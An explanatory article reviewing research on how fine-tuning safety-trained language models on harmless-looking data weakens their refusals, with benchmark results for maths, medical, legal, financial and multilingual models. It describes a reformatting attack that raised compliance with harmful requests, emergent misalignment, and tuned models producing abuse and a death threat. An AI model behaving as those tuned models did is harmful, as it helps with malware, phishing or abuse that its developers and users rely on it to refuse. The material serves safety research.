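# Curating harmless-looking training data for safety, and whether it prevents harm from fine-tuning

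## Fine-tuning, safety training and what counts as harmless data

Safety-aware data curation means choosing fine-tuning examples with their effect on a language model's safety in mind. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task or domain. A tutoring company might use maths problems, and a telecoms firm might use its own manuals. Companies usually start from a model that has had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first showed that fine-tuning can remove some of this behaviour even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Curation is meant to prevent this, either by removing the examples most likely to do damage or by adding examples of safe behaviour.

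### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce particular answers to particular requests. Qi and colleagues write each training example as a system prompt s (the developer's standing instructions), a user's message u and a target answer a. Training looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

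Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each term is a penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. Software computes the penalty token by token. It is 0.69 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5, and only 0.11 for a token at 0.9. For each small batch of examples, the training algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. One full pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

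The sum does not include requests outside the dataset. If a model being fine-tuned on algebra stops refusing to write phishing emails, the penalty does not go up, so the procedure does not correct the change.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven tasks at rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy but a larger loss of safety, so a customer who checks only accuracy will tend to pick the more damaging setting.

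Adjusting all of a model's billions of weights takes expensive hardware, so fine-tuning services typically use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r sets how thin B and A are and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Zhang and colleagues used rank 16 and a scaling factor of 32 in *DataRx* and still measured large losses of safety, so training few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

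### What safety training adds

After its first training on web text, a model can plausibly continue text on any subject. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and to decline some of them. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual commercial sequence. The provider runs supervised fine-tuning on instructions, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences between answers. It then offers the resulting chat model through an online interface. A customer uploads a training file, and the service runs a second, lighter round of fine-tuning on it, usually with LoRA. Nobody repeats the expensive earlier stage, so the provider is in effect assuming that the model will still refuse what it was trained to refuse.

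*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) accepts both refusals and safe, constructive answers as outcomes of safety training. A constructive answer might point someone who asks about self-harm towards help. The distinction matters for curation because a safety example (a request and answer pair that shows safe behaviour) can contain either kind of answer.

### Harmless requests, correct answers

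Benign data means training examples in which neither the request nor the answer is harmful when read on its own. The pairs below are made-up examples in the style of three datasets that appear in *DataRx*: GSM8K (school maths problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and DocBlocks (text in English and Chinese).

| Kind of data | Request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and three times as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell that day? | 3 × 12 = 36 in the afternoon; 12 + 36 = 48 loaves |
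| Medical exam question | A woman has been tired for months. Her red blood cells are small and pale, and her iron stores are low. Which diagnosis fits best: (A) iron deficiency, (B) vitamin B12 deficiency, (C) an overactive thyroid? | A |
| Translation | Translate into Chinese: "The library opens at nine." | 图书馆九点开门。 |

The maths problem has no connection with harm. Medicine is a less clear case, since an exam question may well concern poisons or overdoses, but the pair above only requires knowledge that a doctor needs, and the answer is right. Whether a faithful translation is harmless depends on the source text, which could be anything from a library's opening hours to instructions for a nerve agent.

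All of this concerns one pair at a time and leaves open what several thousand such pairs do to a model's weights. Ordinary tools for checking data are of limited use for that question. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of authors, reports that filters built to spot toxic text miss the harmless-looking examples that weaken safety.

Much of the research uses Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general requests and answers, rather than specialised data. Lyu and colleagues object that customers would have no good reason to train a modern chat model on Alpaca, because such models can already follow instructions and the training made Llama 2 Chat worse at it. Some caution is needed in applying results from these two datasets to a maths or medical one.

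Data on a harmless subject can still be harmful if the answers are wrong. Suppose a driver asks whether worn-out brake pads can wait, and the target answer is that they will be fine for another year. A filter that looks for dangerous topics would let the pair through because it is about car maintenance, but the pair is not benign, since the answer could get someone killed. A company could end up with such pairs by accident, through an outdated manual or a careless annotator. Checking the answers for correctness would catch the brake-pad pair, but not the examples about the loaves, the anaemia and the library, whose answers are already correct.

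### Three ways a tuned model can go wrong

The most obvious harm from fine-tuning is that the model answers harmful requests it used to refuse, which can happen even when the training data is entirely benign. For example, after a developer fine-tunes a chat model on maths problems, the model might agree to write an email that impersonates a bank to collect account details.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on bad answers in one narrow subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the case that gave the phenomenon its name, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write computer code with security holes and it then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Such a model can behave badly even when the question is ordinary and harmless.

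Context confusion occurs when a model applies behaviour that is right in its training subject to another subject where it is wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, give the example of data retention. Scientists should keep their research data so that others can check the results. A model trained to give this advice may also tell the maker of a mobile app to keep its users' sensitive data, which could violate their privacy. Context confusion differs from emergent misalignment in that every training answer was correct in its own setting. It is also narrow, appearing in a particular neighbouring subject, so a general safety test may miss it.

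### How researchers measure harm

The procedure for measuring the first of these harms is fairly standard. Researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and count the unsafe answers. Three such lists appear repeatedly in this research.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 involve only text and the rest include an image. They fall into seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violations. Qi and colleagues went through the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI and wrote 30 requests for each of 11 prohibited uses, 330 in all. Later papers call this list HEx-PHI.

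DirectHarm4 has 400 requests, 100 each on malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Lyu and colleagues built it after noticing that some fine-tuned models did well on an older test but still failed on particular kinds of request. They looked through about ten categories and kept the four that most easily drew harmful answers. Because they chose categories where models were weak, a DirectHarm4 score doesn't estimate how often a model fails in general. But the requests are direct and use no tricky wording, so a safety-trained model should refuse them easily.

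Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge model, to label each answer safe or unsafe, or to score it. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer the judge considers unsafe. The term comes from security testing, but the "attack" may be just a plain request. If a model receives 400 requests and the judge marks 51 answers unsafe, the rate is 51 ÷ 400 = 0.1275, or 12.75%. Zhang and colleagues report this rate in *DataRx* for Llama 3 8B Instruct on DirectHarm4 before any fine-tuning. The same test gave 9.5% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 65.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct, so safety-trained models can start from very different rates. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the researchers subtract the rate before it from the rate after. If a fine-tuned Llama gave 124 unsafe answers, its rate would be 31%,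 a rise of 18.25 percentage points.

Papers do not all count the same way, and one has to check before comparing their numbers:

- In both *DataRx* and *DataShield* the judge is Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built for the purpose, which returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.
- Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. An answer that scored 4 does not show up in their rate.
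- Hossain and colleagues counted every answer that lacked a refusal keyword. On that rule, a reply to a phishing request that explains how to recognise phishing is a successful attack.

Keyword rules are also sensitive to the limit on how much text the model may produce. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%.

Results vary even when the method is fixed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They tested it on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe requests, with some randomness in how the model picked its words. In the most extreme case, after four epochs, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The judge was also imperfect, with an agreement with human annotators of 0.81 on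 Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. A gap of a few points between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence that one dataset is safer than the other.

A model can also get an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Researchers therefore test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The usual test is *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). It has 250 safe questions that share words with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. In the 2023 paper, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

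Lists of harmful requests don't help much with context confusion, where the question itself is innocent. Bakman and colleagues instead wrote questions in the neighbouring subject and had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if its misalignment score was 70 or above, and as coherent if its coherence score was above 50. The scoring prompt and thresholds come from earlier work on emergent misalignment.

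### Screening and adding

Curation has two parts, which a developer can use separately or together. One is screening, which means scoring training examples for their likely effect on safety and removing the worst. In one *DataShield* experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 benign examples by estimated risk, removed the riskiest 20%, and trained on the remaining 8,000. Scoring is the hard part because none of these examples looks dangerous on the surface.

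The other part is to add safety examples, the simplest of which are harmful requests paired with refusals. The mixing ratio is the number of safety examples as a share of the task examples. At 100:1 (task to safety), the ratio in the main *DataRx* experiments, a set of 10,000 task examples gets 100 safety examples, or 1%, for a total of 10,100. Ratios in the literature vary widely, and Bakman and colleagues used up to 4,000 safety examples for 1,000 task examples, or 400%. If a developer screens the task data first, the ratio applies to the examples that remain, so a set cut from 10,000 to 8,000 needs 80 safety examples at 100:1.

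## Controlled experiments: how much safety is lost on harmless specialised data

Whether curation is worth the effort depends partly on how much safety a model loses without it. In tests before and after fine-tuning on benign data, some models show no measurable loss, while others answer most harmful requests afterwards. The loss depends largely on which model the developer starts from and how hard they train it.

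### The first measurements

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 7 billion weights, each for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly. They then tested the models on their own list of 330 prohibited requests. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the rates here count only answers that scored 5.

After training on Alpaca, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% (1 answer to 53) for Llama 2. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Harmless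 data did much less damage, but developers who use it have less reason to check for damage.

The Llama runs followed the official recommended settings, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. When Qi and colleagues raised the rate to 0.00005 and made the batches smaller, safety generally got worse. Training for more epochs didn't reliably make it worse. They suspect that a model trained for too long on one dataset gets worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

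The losses also varied by subject, which an average over all 330 requests doesn't show. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety fell most.

### Tasks with right answers

Much specialised data looks different from Alpaca and Dolly because a maths problem or multiple-choice question has a right answer, often a very short one. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions might learn to pick the correct letter and otherwise change little.

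Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *Do as I Do (Safely)*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on seven public datasets, including GSM8K's school maths problems and several sets of true-or-false and sentence-completion questions. On the Harmful Instructions list, the model gave no unsafe answers before or after training on any of the seven. On the Harmful Questions list, its attack success rate was 19% before training and between 14% and 18% after. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of the datasets, PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and neither became noticeably less safe. They concluded that benign users were unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident.

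Eiras and colleagues contrasted this with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues had reported for Llama 2. They described the conditions as the same, but Qi and colleagues had used a different list of requests and a different judge model, and had fine-tuned all the weights, whereas Eiras and colleagues used LoRA. The contrast between general and specialised data may be real, but these two sets of numbers can't establish it.

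Zhang and colleagues began *DataRx*, a paper mainly about choosing safety examples, with a preliminary study that reached the opposite conclusion. Three of its seven tasks (GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) also appear in the earlier study. The table gives the attack success rates after one epoch on the task data alone, at a learning rate of 0.0002, the higher of the two they used. Each figure is the average of three tests (DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI).

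| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 30.96% | 15.63% | 90.27% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 15.51% | 21.11% | 84.25% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 21.43% | 20.51% | 75.59% |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 16.47% | 21.09% | 77.12% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 14.87% | 17.51% | 74.55% |
| Magicoder (computer code) | 28.48% | 20.67% | 81.92% |
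| DocBlocks (English to Chinese) | 13.96% | 16.89% | 67.53% |
| Average | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |

This table doesn't show the loss of safety directly. The starting rates, from 9.5% for Qwen2.5 to 65.5% for Mistral, come from DirectHarm4 alone, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from a three-test average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each model with itself, the higher learning rate substantially increased the loss in all three models and on most tasks. Mistral, which was the least safe at the start, lost a good deal of safety even at the lower learning rate.

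The subject of a dataset is a poor predictor of how much safety a model loses. GSM8K did the most harm to Llama 3 and Mistral but the least to Qwen2.5. Llama 3's rate was also about twice as high after GSM8K as after MATH, though both datasets consist of maths problems. Medical exam questions, which sound riskier than school arithmetic, did relatively little harm to any of the three models.

### Why the two studies disagree

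Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that earlier work relied on models with stronger safety training and on low learning rates. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Eiras and colleagues trained everything at 0.00002, the lower of the two rates in *DataRx*.

That learning rate was too low for some of their tasks. On WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%, Llama 2's accuracy rose only from 50.91% to 52.01%. Llama 3 reached 84.61% on the same task in *DataRx* at the higher rate. Llama 3 is a newer model, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap, but a developer whose model scored 52% would surely try other settings. Eiras and colleagues assume that benign users choose whatever gives the best accuracy on the task, but they applied this assumption to the wording and layout of the training data and did not vary the learning rate. If such users also raise the learning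 rate to improve accuracy, the reassuring result no longer applies to them.

The starting model also matters, but it can't fully explain the differences in safety loss. Mistral raises the *DataRx* results, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also lost more safety at the higher rate, and both started with fairly low attack success rates.

The results may also depend on the choice of test. Llama 2 scored 0% on Harmful Instructions before and after training, so that list may be too easy to reveal a moderate loss of safety. DirectHarm4, one of the three lists behind the *DataRx* averages, targets known weak spots. Fraser and colleagues report that Lyu and colleagues, who created DirectHarm4, found that training on GSM8K compromised the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat. Eiras and colleagues report no loss for the same model and dataset.

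The data's format is a less obvious explanation. Eiras and colleagues also tested what a malicious user could do with task data that passes a content filter. In one test, another language model rewrote each question as an instruction with a full-sentence answer. The content remained harmless, but after training on PIQA in this form, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 64.42% of the Harmful Instructions list, up from 0%. Llama 3 reached 64.04% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 29.42%. The effect varied a lot between datasets, and the rate with GSM8K was only 2.12%.

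Eiras and colleagues treat this rewriting as an attack, but a company that wants its assistant to reply in complete sentences might rewrite its data the same way without bad intentions. They could object that the rewriting lowers accuracy, since Llama 2 got 75.67% of PIQA questions right after training on the rewritten data and 81.18% after training on the ordinary data. A developer interested only in the test score would therefore avoid the rewriting, but one building a chatbot for customers might well accept the lower score.

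The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a model with strong safety training can keep refusing harmful requests after being trained gently on short answers in a fixed format. The claim that benign users are safe is too broad, because a developer who departs from any of those conditions would have to test the model to know whether it still refuses them.

### Training in other languages

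Companies also fine-tune models to make them more useful in a particular language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied how this affects safety, using 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs. They generated the pairs in English, using Dolly as a model, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language separately, with three seeds each. The content was general rather than specialised, but keeping it the same across languages let them isolate the effect of language.

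They tested every model on SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of the training data. These are the rates for the smallest models on the English test, averaged over the three seeds:

| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
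| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma 3 1B lost the most safety. Hindi data did the most damage on the English test, while Portuguese data did the most on the test in the language of the training data, raising the model's rate from 17.7% to 60.3%. Only Irish data did not cause a sharp increase, but it's hard to say whether the language or the poor translations explain this. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

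A developer who ran only the standard English test would have missed the loss of safety in the larger Gemma model, which has 4 billion weights. Its rate of complying with harmful requests on that test hardly changed after English training and generally fell after training in other languages. But when Hawkins and colleagues tested the Portuguese-trained version in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before.

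Qwen3 0.6B seems to have become safer, but this is probably a sign of damage, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests after training. When the researchers extended training to five epochs, attack success rates often dropped to zero across the models, and they again attribute this to a collapse in the models' abilities.

The main runs in these experiments used fairly aggressive training, with LoRA's scaling ratio α/r set to 8. At a gentler setting of 2, Gemma 3 1B's rate on the English test still rose from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%, depending on the language. The settings therefore account for much, but not all, of the increase.

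Model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a smaller follow-up at the gentler setting, Llama 3.1 8B became less safe on the English test, and its safety fell more after training on English data than on Hindi data. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights started with higher rates of unsafe answers, and those rates fell. The direction of the change appears to depend on the model family, so it is risky to apply results from one family to another. Scores on a short test of general knowledge sometimes rose and sometimes fell as models became less safe, so general ability was no guide to safety.

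### How much results move by chance

Hawkins and colleagues averaged three training runs per language, which was sensible because results can vary between runs. Fraser and colleagues measured how much results change when only unimportant details of the experiment change. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 pairs from each of Dolly and Alpaca, repeated every run with five random seeds, and tested the models after each of five epochs.

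As much as nine points could depend on the training seed, and chance also affects the results when a finished model is tested, because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random those choices are. Fraser and colleagues tested the same finished model on SORRY-Bench five times at a temperature of 0.7 and got a different rate each time. The fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. In one case, a model rebuked the user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, but produced the abuse on another attempt.

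Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models somewhat less safe on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have found the opposite. The effect of training for more epochs is also unsettled. In these experiments, more epochs either raised the rate further or left it at its already higher level, but Qi and colleagues found no consistent increase.

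Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to versions without "Instruct" in their names. Those are normally the raw models, which have had little or no safety training. If the study used raw models, it is weak evidence about how much of its safety training a model loses. Its findings about random variation are less affected, because they concern repeated runs of the same procedure.

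Changing only the random seed can shift results by a few points, so a researcher who claims a small gain from curation needs several runs on each dataset and should report the spread. A fall from 60% to 15% would be much harder to attribute to chance.

The same caution applies to the results above. In the Eiras study, the models picked their words with some randomness, so the drop from 19% to between 14% and 18% is best read as no change. Zhang and colleagues removed this randomness, which helps, but they give a single rate for each model and task, so the small differences between tasks in their table may not mean much. The gap between Llama 3 (20.24%) and Mistral (78.75%) is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

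Fraser and colleagues also warn about comparing datasets of different sizes. With the same batch size and number of epochs, a larger dataset gives the model more updates, so any difference in safety might come from the amount of training. If a developer curates a dataset by removing 20% of the examples, the model gets about 20% fewer updates and may keep more of its safety for that reason alone. A fair comparison would use the original dataset with the same number of examples removed at random.

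### What a before-and-after test can establish

This design can show cause. The model, the requests and the system prompt stay the same, so a large change that recurs across seeds must come from the fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the content of the data mattered or whether any fine-tuning would reduce safety. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had the original Llama model write the answers, then trained it on those. Its attack success rate was much lower than after training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions the model even became safer after one epoch. So the damage comes largely from the content or style of the answers, which a developer can change.

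The design is much less informative about the most capable models. The open models in these experiments have at most 14 billion weights, and outsiders can usually fine-tune larger commercial models only through the provider's own service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini this way in 2025, its attack success rate fell after training on Dolly and on Alpaca. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the tuned model became available, and there may have been other safeguards that customers can't see, so outsiders can't tell what the training did by itself. The model tuned on Dolly also produced a death threat and other abuse of a kind the original had not, so the overall rate did not capture every change.

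These datasets are also quite unlike a company's files. GSM8K and MedQA each contain one kind of question, neatly organised, whereas a telecoms firm's data might combine manuals, support chats and billing rules, with mistakes in all of them. The experiments can't show whether such a mixture damages safety more than its parts do.

The tests are also artificial. Researchers send harmful requests one at a time, often to a model with no other protection. A school's maths tutor would have a system prompt and perhaps a filter on its answers, and few pupils would ask it for malware. Llama 3's 30.96% after training on GSM8K therefore means that the model complies with about three in ten harmful requests when nothing else stops it, not that three in ten conversations with such a tutor would go wrong. The judge model checks only whether an answer is unsafe, and nobody has tried to run the malware to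 see whether it works.

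## Safety of published medical, legal and financial models

Developers have released many specialised models, often trained on messier data than the public datasets used in the controlled experiments. Researchers can compare such a model with the general model it came from by sending both the same harmful requests. The results for medical models conflict, and two studies reach opposite conclusions about one family, UltraMedical. Researchers have published safety scores for legal and financial models, but hardly any comparisons with the original general models.

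### Medical models in charge of a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated robot that helps patients. Each model read a description of the patient room and the robot's 11 skills, such as picking up an object, and then received one order. It could refuse or reply with commands in a fixed format.

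The 270 harmful orders, mostly written by GPT-4.1, fall into nine categories of 30, including delaying emergency help, stealing supplies and breaching privacy. One order is for the robot to show a patient's health records on the room's television. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics. The violation rate, the share of responses that broke at least one principle, averaged 54.4% across the 72 models and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

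For 14 medical models, Nakao and Takemoto also tested the general counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only 7 of the 14 were safer than their counterparts, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. The study had only 14 pairs, many of them built on the same few Llama models, so a moderate average effect in either direction remains possible.

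Although safer by comparison, UltraMedical probably still complied with most of the harmful orders. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, with an average of 80.7%. That group is too large to consist only of Meta's own models, so it probably includes UltraMedical.

### The same models answering typed questions

UltraMedical did far worse in a test with ordinary written requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MedHarm, a list of 1,100 dangerous medical requests on subjects such as poisoning and overdose. About 40% are disguised as professional requests, for instance by claiming that the details are for a toxicology report. The judge model, GPT-5 mini, marked an answer unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 91% of a 200-request sample.

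The table gives the share of unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B Aloe appears twice because the result depends heavily on the general model used for comparison.

| Medical model | General model | General model's rate | Medical model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Medical-Finetuned | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 8B (raw) | 59.7% | 23.9% |
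| Aloe | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 23.9% |

The findings on UltraMedical probably conflict partly because the Llama models it was compared with were not equally safe in both tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuses nearly every typed request in MedHarm, so a medical version could become much less safe. As robot controllers, Llama models obeyed most harmful orders even before medical fine-tuning. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that safety training carries over poorly when a model has to reply in a fixed command format. UltraMedical may also have broken fewer rules because it became worse at writing robot commands. The researchers checked whether models refused harmless orders, but that check might miss a model that tries to obey and fails.

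MedGemma shows a similar gap between chat and robot tests. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found that MedGemma 1.5 4B refused 99% of 466 unsafe medical queries. An earlier 4B version had a violation rate above 80% in the robot test. The results aren't directly comparable because the versions differ, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on a chat test for a model that will control equipment.

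Li and colleagues present Aloe as the exception among medical models because its rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.7% in the raw Llama model to 23.9%, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. But the raw model had not been through Meta's safety training, and ordinary instruction tuning might also have taught Aloe to refuse some requests. A hospital choosing between Aloe and the standard chat model would care more about how those two compare, and Aloe gives unsafe answers about 15 times as often as the chat model.

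### Harm that depends on the profession

Professionals can do serious damage with requests that are harder to recognise as harmful than requests for malware or phishing emails. In one finance item from *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an adviser wants to recommend a company to clients without mentioning that he owns part of it. Recommending a company and owning shares in it are each harmless, but the request is unethical because an adviser has a duty to disclose the conflict of interest. DirectHarm4 has no category for such requests, so it can't detect whether a model helps with them.

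Hui and colleagues based the benchmark on the professional codes of the CFA Institute (for finance), the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association. They got language models to write requests that each broke one rule, using known tricks to get around the models' refusals. Three annotators reviewed every request, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered harmful. The benchmark has 911 requests in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Hui and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, though they needed a bachelor's degree with relevant coursework and a pass in an ethics quiz, not a professional licence. Two judge models score each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

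Some of the items are questions an honest person might ask, such as whether a doctor may withhold a negative test result. Hui and colleagues treat an answer as safe if it explains the doctor's duty to disclose. They also tested the models for over-refusal.

Medicine has several such benchmarks. The robot study was modeled on MedSafetyBench, which also starts from the American Medical Association's principles but tests written dialogue. Li and colleagues describe CARES as a test of medical safety under adversarial prompts, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. They argue that neither benchmark focuses closely enough on practical details that could cause physical harm, a gap MedHarm is meant to fill.

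General and medical tests can rank models quite differently. On DirectHarm4, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct appeared slightly safer than Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MedHarm, the same Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of requests, against 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama versions and the judges differ, but a developer who chose Qwen for a medical product because of its DirectHarm4 result could be choosing the less safe model. Llama's result also shows that general safety training can protect against harm in professional fields fairly well.

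Hui and colleagues tested 19 models, including two from AdaptLLM, a project by Cheng, Huang and Wei (2024) that adapted language models to biomedicine, finance and law. AdaptLLM's finance model was among the less harmful specialised models. DISC-LawLLM, Saul-7B-Instruct and the finance model FS-LLaMA did worse, frequently helping with unethical requests that resembled ordinary client questions. Hui and colleagues speculate that AdaptLLM's finance data may have contained clearer examples of following the rules.

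Their tests can't show whether AdaptLLM's training made the models less safe, because they didn't include the general models that AdaptLLM started from. They also didn't test its biomedicine model. Gan and colleagues cite the AdaptLLM paper to support the claim that specialisation weakens safety, but their own experiments cover three other specialised models, also without the general models they were built from. A specialised model's poor score is a good reason not to deploy it, but without the general model's score for comparison, it isn't evidence that specialisation made the model less safe.

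### One recipe across three domains

Training the specialised models with a single recipe can avoid some of these problems. Paramkusham (2026) did this with three small chat models in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. These were not published products, but the study covers medicine, law and finance under similar conditions, with three random seeds for each combination. The healthcare data consisted of medical exam questions and questions about research abstracts. The legal data came from court cases and contracts, and the finance data from general financial questions and news sentences.

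Paramkusham measured two aspects of trustworthiness. The first was truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its probability that a model gives to the true answers. The second was the share of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that the model did not refuse, with refusals identified by a list of phrases.

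| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Gemma 2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Healthcare data did the most damage to both models on both measures, although medical exam questions had been among the less damaging tasks in *DataRx*. Gemma lost 13% of its truthfulness score after healthcare training and 11% after finance training. Llama became slightly more truthful after training on law or finance, but its refusals weakened a little, so neither measure can replace the other. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the harmful requests even before training, so its score on this test could not fall.

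An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. This figure was too high because the scoring software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the tuned model often wrote a curly one. Once Paramkusham corrected this, the rate fell to the 10.2% in the table. The corrected figures still count nonsensical answers as failures to refuse.

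Paramkusham also added supposed safety data to the task data, which made Gemma much less likely to refuse requests. After healthcare training, the share of requests it didn't refuse was 44.7 percentage points higher with the extra data than without it. Results also varied widely between random seeds, with rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% for three seeds trained on finance data. The added answers came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of chatbot answers that people preferred, and most of them are helpful replies rather than refusals. Training Gemma on such answers alone raised the rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The healthcare runs with extra data also made nearly three times as many weight updates as those without it, so the added answers may not account for the whole increase.

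### What UltraMedical's gain says about curation

Comparisons of published models have the advantage of covering models that people can download and use. But developers choose the data, the training method and the starting model together, and may do further safety work or repair a model after training, so a drop in safety could come from any of these. Medical subject matter alone can't explain the difference between UltraMedical and Medical-Finetuned, for example. According to Li and colleagues, both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had medical training, but one gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of MedHarm requests and the other to 4.8%.

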